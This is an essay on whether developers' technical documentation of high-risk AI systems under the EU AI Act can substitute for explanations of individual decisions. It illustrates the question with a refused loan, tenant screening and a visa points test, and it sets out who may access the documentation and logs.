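# Can Technical Documentation of AI Systems Replace Explanations of Individual Decisions?

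## Documenting a system and explaining a decision

Technical documentation is a developer's written record of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's purpose, design, data, testing and limitations. An individual explanation is an account, given to the person concerned, of why an organisation decided their case as it did. European Union law provides for both in fields such as lending and recruitment, and US law has long required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

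Technical documentation and explanations of individual decisions are both called transparency. Relying on documentation alone is attractive because a developer writes it once for a whole system, while the organisation using the system has to produce a new explanation for each person with a right to one. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) weighs that burden against the usefulness of explanations in arguing that only decisions with significant and adverse effects should require one. If the documentation is complete and accurate, an explanation might seem redundant.

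### One refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank uses a scorecard it bought from a software company. The scorecard awards points in four categories and compares the total with a pass mark of 600.

| Heading | Her points | Maximum | Her points with a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 160 | 200 | 160 |
| Time at current address | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| Missed payments | 130 | 250 | 250 |
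| Share of available credit in use | 110 | 150 | 110 |
| Total | 490 | 750 | 610 |

The bank turns the applicant down because her score is 110 points too low. But the missed payments in her file belong to someone else. With her own clean record, she would have scored 610 and passed.

Suppose that the software company has documented the scorecard well. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that regulates AI systems according to their risk, treats credit scoring as high-risk and sets minimum requirements for its documentation. *Annex IV* of the Act lists these requirements, which include the system's general logic, the relevance of its different parameters, the provenance of the training data, the test reports and the degree of accuracy for particular groups of people. For the scorecard, the documentation would cover the four headings and their maximum points, the reasons for giving missed payments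 the greatest weight, the past loans from which the developer derived the points, and how well the score predicted repayment. A conscientious developer would also record known weaknesses, such as the fact that credit files sometimes contain another person's entries. Suppose this happens in one file out of a hundred, and the developer has recorded that figure.

The whole record can be true, and it is the same for her, for a neighbour who passed with 700 and for someone who will apply next year. No item in Annex IV concerns a single applicant. She could read all of it and learn that one file in a hundred is wrong, but she would have no way to know that hers is.

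An individual explanation starts from her file. The bank would tell her that she scored 490 against a pass mark of 600, and that missed payments account for 120 of the 260 points she lost. It would also tell her which account those payments were on, and that she would have scored 610 without them. The points lost under each heading are a simple feature attribution, which measures how much each input raised or lowered one result. The statement that she would have scored 610 is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different in her data for the decision to change. She sees that she has never held that account, so she can dispute the missed payments.

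She can also tell from the same sums which changes would not have helped. Full marks under any two of the other three headings would bring her to 590 at most, so paying down her credit cards would not have got her the loan, even with a large pay rise.

### The rule and the result

A little notation makes the difference exact. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, treat a scoring system as a function f that takes a person's data and returns a score. The person gets the loan if the score reaches a threshold t. Write x for the data in the applicant's file, and x* for the data as they would stand if the file were correct. With t = 600:

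f(x) = 160 + 90 + 130 + 110 = 490, a refusal

f(x*) = 160 + 90 + 250 + 110 = 610, a loan

Both lines use the same rule f. The developer made no mistake in the rule, and the bank applied it properly. The decision was still wrong because the bank applied the rule to x when the true input was x*.

Technical documentation describes f and its average performance. An accuracy figure is the share of test cases in which the score predicted repayment correctly. Even if accuracy is 95 per cent, the score may be wrong about her, and a separate figure for women, or for people of her age, is still an average over a smaller group. An individual explanation concerns f(x), the result for one person's data. It usually also uses the value of f at another point, such as x*, because showing her what difference the missed payments made requires a comparison.

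Other writers draw a similar distinction. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, separates global explanations, which give a general overview of how a system works, from local ones, which apply to a given case. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, uses the same terms. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* between process-based explanations, which demonstrate good practice in designing and running a system, and outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result of a specific decision. The ICO asks organisations to consider both when they plan what to tell people, so it treats information about design as potentially relevant to the person refused. But it classes the sources and quality of the training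 data as process and the input data behind a specific decision as outcome, and only the input data would have revealed the stranger's missed payments.

The distinction between documenting a system and explaining a decision is less firm than the notation suggests, because anyone who has both f and x can work out f(x). If the software company published its whole points table, an applicant could do the bank's sum herself, and for a scorecard this simple the documentation would give her much of the explanation. But she knows only x*, the facts of her own life, and doesn't know x, the contents of the file. She would arrive at 610, expect the loan, and learn from the refusal only that something differed from what she believed.

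The German credit bureau SCHUFA calculates a score between 100 and 999 by adding up points for twelve criteria, and it publishes the point tables. For time at the current address, a person gets no points in the first seven months, 63 in the tenth year and 94 from the twentieth. A person with no payment default on file gets 264 points. Someone who has settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default remains unpaid. It applies the same tables to everyone, using the information it has stored about each person. It also offers a personal account with an explanation tool.

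*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes complaints about the new score from March to May 2026. Some people said that when they asked SCHUFA about their own scores, they got only general remarks on the procedure. One person disputed how long the file said they had lived at an address. They said SCHUFA would correct the entry only if they provided an official certificate, which costs money, and did not disclose where the data had come from. The public table shows what another year at an address is worth, but this dispute was about the entry in the file. The cases give the complainants' side. Advice centres chose them because they were striking, so vzbv warns against drawing any conclusion about how common they are.

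The same complaints are evidence that publishing a rule does some good. Several people objected to the criteria themselves. One asked what a flat had to do with finances, and another asked why a longer history with a credit card should count in a person's favour. People can make these objections to f without an explanation of their individual decisions.

### Who holds which information

The AI Act calls the software company the "provider". The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines this as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. "Developer" is the plainer word. The bank is the deployer, the organisation using the system under its own authority. A bank that built its own scorecard would be both developer and deployer. The applicant is the affected person, a term Article 3 does not define, although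 it defines 68 others. A supervisory authority is a public body that checks whether developers and deployers follow the law. The Act calls the main one the market surveillance authority.

Each of them knows something different about the refusal. The developer has the design of f, the training data and the test results, but normally never sees the applicant's file. It writes the technical documentation for authorities and for the outside bodies that assess some systems before they go on sale, and must keep it available to the authorities for ten years. For systems like the scorecard, the duty to write it begins on 2 December 2027, the date Günther and colleagues give for the Act's requirements on stand-alone high-risk systems. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, addresses its guide to technical documentation only to developers, but adds that deployers must sometimes have access to the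 resulting documents, such as the instructions for use. These instructions are the part of the developer's information that must reach the bank.

The bank has the instructions, the applicant's data x, the score f(x) and its own reasons for relying on the score. The authority can read the documentation, but has little reason to examine this applicant's file unless she complains. The applicant has only a refusal letter, but she alone knows that she never missed those payments.

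Dirutigliano and Baldini describe the gap between decision-makers and the people subject to their decisions as an informational asymmetry. Here the gap runs in both directions, because the bank knows what is in the file and the applicant knows what is true. The error is found only when somebody compares the two. The developer gives technical documentation to the authority and some of it to the bank. Even if the law or the developer allowed the applicant to see it too, she would still not have seen her file. An individual explanation from the bank would give her some of x.

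### Three meanings of "replace"

Whether documentation can replace explanations is really three questions, and someone can answer yes to one and no to another without contradiction.

In terms of purpose, documentation can substitute for an explanation only if it serves the same purposes for the affected person. Good documentation may help an authority find a fault in f and order the developer to repair it. That could help thousands of later applicants but leave the refused applicant with a stranger's debts in her file. The ICO's list of purposes for giving reasons includes challenging a decision and changing one's behaviour to get a better result next time. She needed figures from her own case to do either.

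Whether a bank that holds complete documentation has met its legal duty to explain depends on who owes what to whom, regardless of how much anyone learns. The AI Act requires the developer to document the system, but a person affected by a decision has a right to an explanation from the organisation that made it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the EU right as a right to an account of how the person's data led to the result, sufficient for that person to check and contest it. Górski sets aside two of the Act's transparency provisions when analysing consumers' rights because those provisions concern what the developer gives the deployer.

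A disclosure can be legally sufficient without being useful, or the reverse. Górski warns of a "regulatory fiction" in which a lender formally complies with a transparency rule but the consumer gains nothing usable. A lender could also publish a points table as detailed as SCHUFA's that helps many applicants, and still owe one of them an explanation of her own case.

Even where documentation cannot replace an explanation, it may be impossible to produce one without the developer's information. The bank can tell the applicant which missed payments are in her file without understanding the scorecard. To tell her that they lowered her score by 120 points, it needs the points table. To tell her that a clean record would have given her a score of 610, it has to apply the scorecard to data other than those in her file. A clerk can do this by hand for a scorecard. For a neural network, whose internal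 workings are too complex to follow, the bank depends on software that estimates what mattered, and on some assurance about how far to trust the estimate.

Günther and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a 32-year-old applicant and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If the model is complex, this advice may no longer hold if she saves more than that, or if she is two years older by the time she has the money. She will naturally assume that it does, and she cannot tell from the advice whether she is right. They propose that whoever supplies the explanation method attach a card stating the range within which such advice remains valid, and they suggest that deployers could base their explanations to affected persons on these cards. Dirutigliano and Baldini argue that explanations also depend on the design of the system, because none is possible unless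 the developer built in some degree of explainability.

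## What an explanation is for

The people who build a decision-making system and the people subject to its decisions ask different questions about it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) gives examples: builders want to know whether the system works as intended and conforms to equality law, while an affected person is more likely to ask whether she is being treated fairly, or what she could do differently next time. Documentation that answers the builders' questions may not answer hers, so whether it can replace an explanation depends on what the explanation would have done for her.

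Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose that explanations should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a different result. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, find three reasons why scholars, technologists and policymakers value explanation. Some value it as a form of respect, some because it enables people to act, and some because it exposes the basis of decisions to criticism. Combining these overlapping lists, and separating wrong data and discrimination from other grounds for complaint, gives six purposes. In the table, f is again the rule and x is the data the deployer used.

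| Purpose | What the affected person can then do | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the decision | Name the facts on which the result depended | The entries in x that made the difference |
| Correcting wrong data | Point to a false entry | The contents of x, and preferably which entries counted |
| Contesting the outcome | Give a ground for reversing the decision | A fault in x, in f, or in how the deployer applied f |
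| Changing her conduct | Choose a step that would bring a different result | The value of f for situations she could reach, and some assurance that f will stay the same |
| Detecting discrimination | Notice that her sex or ethnicity, say, or a stand-in for it, counted against her | The criteria in f, and usually other people's results |
| Being treated as someone owed reasons | Require an answer from whoever decided | A decision-maker with a duty to account to her |

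### Understanding, correcting and contesting

In a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues vary only the facts they name. They take the idea from the philosophy of knowledge, where q explains a person's belief in p if the person would stop believing p once q were false. In their example, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but doesn't justify it. Similarly, an applicant can understand exactly why a lender refused her without knowing whether the reason was good.

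Correcting data requires less understanding but more detail. EU data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, but on Wachter and colleagues' 2017 reading, it does not require the deployer to say which entries influenced the decision. If the deployer holds a lot of data, a person may have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual narrows the search to the few items that affected the decision.

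Selbst and Barocas object that counterfactuals do little to help someone contest a decision unless the data are inaccurate or incomplete, noting that this is the only example Wachter and colleagues offer. Wachter and colleagues argue that an applicant can show that a system has her income wrong without knowing why it considers income. But an applicant whose data are right and who thinks the rule gives income too much weight needs to know the rule and the case for it.

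How much the reasons help also depends on what happens after she objects. If an official decides the case again without using the system, the reasons for the original result have no practical effect on the new decision. If the official takes the system's assessment into account, or the system runs again on corrected data, she needs to know what to object to.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), a different work from Dirutigliano and Baldini's of the same title, discusses a case that shows how little someone can learn from a result alone. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in the United States. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint.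 Vredenburgh argues that most people without a lawyer for a father would not have complained, because they would not have known what the score implied. They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking that the test was relevant to the job. Those reasons concern the design of the system, so good documentation could contain them.

### Conduct, discrimination and respect

Advice about what to do differently is useful only if the rule stays the same until the person applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a deployer could freeze the model for her, or promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. They also warn that changing one fact can change others, as when someone changes career to earn more, which affects more than her income. Selbst and Barocas object more fundamentally that such advice takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility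 for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected.

Individual explanations are weakest at detecting discrimination. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias. Documentation can do more, as Selbst and Barocas illustrate with an imaginary lender that scores people on their social media data. Journalists find that the model disadvantages black applicants, and some of them sue. When asked why social media should bear on credit, the engineer can only point to a connection in the data. But if the developers had documented their choices, the record might show that they tested the model with and without the social media data and found a smaller racial disparity when the data were included. An explanation of one applicant's refusal would not include that comparison, which helps explain why the rule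 is what it is. Selbst and Barocas propose this kind of record as a "necessary complement" to an explanation of the model, not as a replacement for it.

Respect is harder to define. Selbst and Barocas cite the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, which found that people may accept a proceeding as fair even when they lose, if they are treated properly. They then set this purpose aside because it gives little guidance on what kind of explanation to provide. But respect does matter to who should provide the explanation, since a developer's manual is written for a general reader and does not come from the organisation that turned her down.

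### The case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh sets out the fullest philosophical argument for a right to explanation. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

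The interest she means is "informed self-advocacy", which combines having a say in the rules, holding decision-makers to account for mistakes, and planning one's conduct around the rules. She thinks it is important enough to justify a right only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. One of her examples is the model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used its results in deciding whom to dismiss, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone who could not explain the measure could justify judging people by it.

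A simple, general explanation takes little work to produce but may be too crude to use, while producing a useful, personal one for everybody might impose an intolerable burden. Vredenburgh resolves this difficulty by asking for less than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. Decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free access to experts who can help them use it. They do not usually owe an account of how the software processed one person's data.

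This comes close to the argument for substitution, though she defends the right. Her best evidence is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. People with seasonal or irregular work were entitled to benefits in the fortnights when they earned little or nothing, but the system wrongly sent many of them debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

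The example is strong, but publicity worked there because the recipients already knew what they had earned and when. Another of Vredenburgh's examples supports the need for individual explanations. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. Previously, a caseworker could have told them which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh presents caseworkers as a kind of expert on the institution, but a caseworker can find a missing signature only by opening the applicant's file, so the applicant gets an individual explanation from the call. Vredenburgh partly allows for this, since she accepts that explanations should be more personal where the stakes are higher, as with credit in a very unequal society.

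### Objections to the right

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that people should be asking for interpretable algorithms. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to other ends, such as justification or non-discrimination. Treating it as the goal hides other ways of achieving those ends. For instance, auditors can check results for bias without understanding how the model works.

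Her argument is a good reason to start from purposes, but it doesn't make individual explanations unnecessary. Counterfactuals don't require anyone to interpret the inside of a model either. And some of the purposes are hard to achieve without individual explanations. Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that a person who wants to challenge or appeal against a decision may need to know how the decision-maker reached it. An audit of the whole system would not provide that information.

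*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) accepts that explanations sometimes matter but argues that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Vredenburgh's version of the right, because it excludes low-stakes decisions and institutions that people can easily avoid. The criticism remains a fair objection to any proposal that every automated decision should come with reasons, including Wachter and colleagues' proposal to give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

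Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) raise the objection to individual explanations that most favours documentation. In *Transparency as design publicity*, they argue that counterfactual explanations oversimplify a model and may mislead the public about the values built into it. They think organisations should publish the system's design and its justification. This would serve public debate about the rule better than letters explaining individual decisions, but it would not help someone whose only complaint is that her file is wrong.

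One kind of disclosure can be valuable without making the other less so. In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) argues that the dispute over individual explanations has obscured how much else the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does to make algorithmic decision-making accountable. She treats the right to explanation as one part of that regime.

### A test for substitution

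Technical documentation can replace an individual explanation if it serves every purpose the explanation would have served for the affected person. She may combine it with anything she already knows. The documentation need not do what the explanation could not have done, such as prove bias across a whole population.

Because a replacement must serve the "same affected person", documentation would not replace explanations even if it prevented more wrong refusals for the same money. A legislature might reasonably prefer documentation in that case, but it would be giving up a benefit to some people for a larger benefit to others, and those who lost their explanations would receive nothing in their place.

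#### A published rule and an unknown file

A landlord uses a tenant-screening service that publishes its entire scoring rule. Everyone starts with 100 points and needs 80 to pass. The service deducts 30 points for an eviction case, 25 for an unpaid court judgment, 10 for late rent and 5 for a gap in the address history, each no more than once. An applicant knows of one gap in her address history, so she expects a score of 95. The landlord rejects her because of her score, but does not disclose the score or the data behind it.

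She can work out a surprising amount from the published rule. Late rent would have left her with 85 points, which is still a pass, so if the service applied its rule correctly, her file must contain an eviction case or a court judgment. She has never been to court, so either her file is wrong or the service misapplied the rule. She can also criticise the rule itself, for example if it penalises tenants who won their eviction cases.

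But she can't tell which of the two entries is in her file, where it came from or whose it is. She has good reason to be suspicious but nothing specific to correct. She also can't improve her chances by changing her behaviour, since the behaviour that counted against her wasn't hers. The documentation fails the test because it does not include her file. If the service also showed her the file, she could work out the rest of the explanation herself.

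#### A points test for a visa

A government grants a work visa to anyone with 70 points. It publishes the whole scale: 30 points for a job offer, 20 for a degree, 20 for a language certificate and 10 for being under 35. Officials have no discretion. An applicant aged 40 sends proof of a job offer and a degree, and receives a refusal without reasons.

She needs no separate explanation of her decision. She had 50 points, and a language certificate would have brought her to exactly 70. Selbst and Powles (2017) argue in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that a description of a system's logic, together with the input data, often explains individual outcomes too. She supplied the input data herself. She can also see that the government gives points for youth, and can object to that openly.

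The published scale would protect her even if the office had made a mistake. Suppose she had also sent the certificate, but a clerk had failed to record it. She would calculate 70 points, know that the refusal was wrong, and could prove it with three documents, without having to find out what the clerk did. The rejected tenant can't do the same, because no document proves that there is no court case against her anywhere.

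The documentation passes the test, though someone who believes that respect requires a personal answer will still find a bare refusal inadequate. But if the government has also published its reasons for the scale, the applicant has the justification for the rule and everything she needs to apply it to herself, so a letter would mainly be a courtesy, since she would learn little from it.

#### A clear reason that nobody can check

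An employer writes to a job applicant that its software rejected her because she has managed staff for only two years, and that she would have made the shortlist with three. The letter is short, specific and easy to act on. But the employer is passing on a reason that the software generated. The developer has released no documentation, and nobody outside the company can run the software on different data.

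The letter makes two claims. The first is that her file records two years of managing staff, which she can check against her own career. If she had managed people for five years, she would spot the error, so even this explanation helps her correct data. The second is that the two years made the difference. Neither she nor the employer can check that, and the software might really have marked her down for a career break.

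If the letter gives a false reason, it could leave her worse off than if it gave none. She might spend another year managing staff and receive the same rejection. Vredenburgh requires explanations to be true because people who act on false ones change their behaviour and gain nothing. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explanations added to an opaque model afterwards "fool's gold". They would rather choose openly between an opaque model and an interpretable one, even where the interpretable one is less accurate. An individual explanation can therefore fail to serve most of its purposes because documentation is missing.

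### When documentation is enough

The visa scale passes because several conditions hold at once:

1. The published rule settles the result completely, with no discretion and no unpublished part.
2. The affected person can apply the rule to her own case, alone or with help that she can actually get.
3. She knows the data that the deployer used, or can prove the facts that it should have used.
4. The documentation gives reasons for the rule, and she can take an objection to someone with the power to change the decision.

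The last condition also applies to explanations. Vredenburgh points out that an explanation of why the state denied someone a benefit cannot overturn the denial unless there is an appeals process.

Rules of this kind exist wherever eligibility depends on a few facts that applicants prove themselves. Credit scoring usually fails the condition about data, because lenders rely on files that other organisations compile. A complex model also fails the second condition, because a developer could publish every number inside a neural network without enabling anybody to predict their own result.

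One remedy is to publish a tool that does the calculation. Selbst and Barocas describe a credit score simulator that shows people the estimated effect of changes they try out. They think this can give users a feel for a simple model, but they fear that users of a complex one will try a few values, settle on the simplest pattern that fits, and come away with a false rule. A simulator also would not help the rejected tenant if it started from the facts as she believes them to be. Vredenburgh's free experts could help her apply a complicated rule, but they too would need to see her file.

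## What the EU AI Act makes developers document, and who can read it

Documentation can replace an explanation only for someone who has access to it. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to write a lot of documentation, mostly for public authorities. Deployers receive some of it, and a little goes into a public register.

### The technical file

The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires a developer to write the technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. It must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for national authorities and notified bodies to check. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess certain products before they go on sale.

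The technical documentation must cover at least the nine points of Annex IV, which the European Commission publishes in full. The table shows how the software company might fill them in for the loan scorecard. The numbers of loans and versions are hypothetical.

| Point in Annex IV | What the scorecard's file might contain |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | The purpose, which is to rank loan applicants by how likely they are to repay; how version 4 differs from version 3; the screen that bank staff see; the instructions for use |
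| 2. Design and development | The four headings and their maximum points; why missed payments carry 250 of the 750; the 80,000 past loans behind the points, their source and how the developer cleaned the records; signed and dated test results from another 20,000 loans; security measures |
| 3. Functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for groups such as women or people under 30; the one credit file in a hundred that contains another person's entries; the data the bank must supply; how staff should oversee the scores |
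| 4. Performance metrics | Why the share of correct predictions is a suitable measure for this scorecard |
| 5. Risk management | The risk of refusing people because of someone else's debts, and what the developer has done about it |
| 6. Changes | Each relevant change since the first version, such as a cut in the points for time at an address |
| 7. Standards | The technical standards the developer followed, or what it did instead |
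| 8. Declaration of conformity | The developer's formal statement that the scorecard meets the Act's requirements |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The plan for collecting results from banks, including errors that applicants report |

The second point requires the developer to record the reasons and assumptions behind its main design choices, and any trade-offs it made in meeting the Act's requirements. This record would interest anyone who objects to the scorecard itself. Suppose the company noticed that the points for time at an address count against young people and recent immigrants. It tried removing them, found that the predictions for everyone got worse, and put them back. That comparison belongs in the file, and it is the kind of record Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep.

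The parts on human oversight come closest to an individual explanation. The developer must assess which technical measures will help deployers interpret the system's output. For the scorecard, one measure could be a screen that breaks down each applicant's score by heading. The file would describe the screen, perhaps with a sample, but only the bank would see this applicant's 130 points for missed payments on it.

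People with very different jobs have to contribute to a file like this. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, offer free templates that divide it into separate documents for data, models and applications. Each team describes its own work and refers to the other documents instead of repeating them. For the scorecard, the data document would trace the 80,000 loans from the original lenders through cleaning and labelling. The model document would contain the points and the test results, and the application document would cover the intended use, the limitations and how staff use the score. Lucaj and colleagues tried the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a neural network that picks out human silhouettes in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. None of these decides whether someone gets a loan or a job, so the trials are limited evidence of how well the templates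 would suit systems that do.

Lucaj and colleagues also recommend treating each version of a document as a fixed record of the system at one moment. If the bank refuses the applicant in January, the software company revises the scorecard's points in March and she complains in June, whoever investigates will need the January version to find out what happened. If the company has overwritten that version, its file will describe a scorecard that the bank never applied to her.

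The developer must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the provision, shows that the duty also covers quality management records and any decisions by notified bodies. Member states must make rules for keeping the documents available if the developer goes bankrupt or closes. A bank might still be using the scorecard after the ten years, when the developer no longer has to keep the file.

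### Logs

The documentation required by Annex IV describes the rule f. The applicant's own data, x, could appear in the logs that the Act also requires. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events in logs automatically. The logs must help people recognise when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and help the developer and the deployer monitor it.

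The Act specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and identify the people who checked the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring. *Record-keeping*, a guide from aai-institute, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. One scorecard might therefore log every entry it used and the points it gave, while another might log only the date and the total.

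Logs must be kept for at least six months, according to *Obligations on providers* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The documentation of how the scorecard works could therefore be kept more than nine years longer than the logs of what it did with the applicant's file. The bank collects the logs by following the developer's instructions, and authorities can ask to see them, but Article 12 gives the applicant no access to them.

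### Instructions and the public register

The bank's main source of information is the instructions for use. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires them to be concise, complete, correct and clear to deployers. They cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and what might reduce it, known risks, human oversight, maintenance and the handling of logs. According to *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these rules are meant to help deployers meet their own obligations under the Act.

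Some items are conditional. The developer must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". Annex IV also requires the relevance of the different parameters and the reasons for the main design choices, but Article 13 does not list either for the instructions. The bank must receive what it needs to interpret a score, which for a simple scorecard may well include the points table. For a more complex system, the developer could lawfully leave much of the rule out of the instructions, which limits what the bank can explain.

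Developers must also register most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database. Stand-alone systems are those the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring or recruitment, rather than because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Under Annex VIII, each entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its input data and operating logic, the declaration of conformity and an electronic copy of the instructions for use. Anyone can read these entries, except those for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control. The applicant could learn from the register that the scorecard counts missed payments, and could read the same general warnings as the bank.

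*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. One of the smaller amendments affects developers who conclude that their system poses no significant risk, even though its use is on the high-risk list. They must still register the system, but the public entry no longer includes a summary of their reasons. They must also still write down their full assessment, which authorities can request. This exception doesn't cover credit scorecards, because they profile people.

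### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many tasks, and other companies build products on it. Article 53 requires its developer to write two sets of documents. The first is a file that national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see. *Annex 11*, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, lists what the file must contain, including the model's intended tasks, design, training data, computing power and energy use.

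The second set, under Annex XII, is for companies that build on the model and need to know what it can and can't do. Developers who release a model under an open licence are exempt from both sets, unless it is one of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

If the software company used a general-purpose model to sort applicants' bank statements, it would be entitled to the Annex XII documents. The Act gives neither the bank nor the applicant a right to them.

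### Later dates and lighter duties

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The amending regulation moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) had already described how companies struggled to turn the Act's abstract obligations into tests and documents that they could apply consistently, and how member states differed in readiness.

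Smaller firms may complete Annex IV using a simplified form that the Commission has to provide. The original Act allowed this for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff, and the amendment extends it to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. All nine points still apply, but the form will determine how much detail these firms have to give. A specialist firm that sells scorecards could easily be small enough to use it.

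Some high-risk systems may never need a file. Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation's recitals, one lawful sale before the deadline exempts later copies of the same model. If the software company first sells its scorecard in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies to other banks in 2030 without writing an Annex IV file, but it has to write one if the first sale is in January 2028. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

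It is unclear which changes would end the exemption. A recital of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The amended Act, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the developer didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements. The change must also affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. A scorecard from before the deadline may never have had such an assessment, so it may have no list of planned changes to compare with. The developer might refit the points to newer loans every year and argue that the design was still the same.

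Another amendment does give some companies more information. If a bank buys a general data-analysis tool and adapts it to score loan applicants, the Act treats the bank as the developer of a high-risk system. The tool's original developer must then give the bank enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. Authorities can now fine the original developer for breaching this duty. The duty doesn't apply if the original developer has clearly specified that nobody is to turn the tool into a high-risk system.

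### Who may open the file

According to the amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems whose assessment involves notified bodies, which are independent assessors. The developer of a credit scorecard carries out the conformity assessment itself, so possibly nobody outside the company will read the file before the scorecard goes on sale.

The market surveillance authority can read the technical documentation afterwards. Article 74 of the Act gives it full access to the documentation and to the data the developer used for training and testing. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and the documentation and tests were not enough. The bank has no general right to the documentation, although the developer may choose to share it.

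Authorities may not freely pass on what they read. *Article 78*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The European Commission's text of *Recital 167* presents confidentiality as a condition for trustful cooperation between authorities. When a police, immigration or asylum authority develops its own high-risk system in certain fields, the technical documentation must stay on that authority's premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may see it.

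Article 77 also gives access to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including data protection authorities and the equality bodies that deal with discrimination. Originally, such a body could request documentation about stand-alone high-risk systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the 2026 amendment, it must send its request to that authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, if necessary, obtain the material from the developer or deployer. The body can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it.

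The amendment also widened the power in one respect, by extending it to any information or documentation that exists under the Act. The original wording covered only the stand-alone high-risk systems, a limit that Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) regretted in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*. They also found it unclear which bodies qualify, for instance whether a consumer protection authority does.

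The European Commission's text of *Article 77* also allows a fundamental rights body to ask for technical tests of a high-risk system if the documentation doesn't show whether someone has broken the law. The amendment left this provision unchanged. The Act therefore provides for cases in which documentation is not enough, even for specialists investigating discrimination.

### Whether the applicant can get the file

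None of these provisions gives an affected person access to the technical file. The bank must tell her that it used a high-risk system in a decision about her (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on deployers*). If she knew the system's name, she could look up its entry in the public register. Article 86 of the Act and the GDPR give her separate rights to information about her own case.

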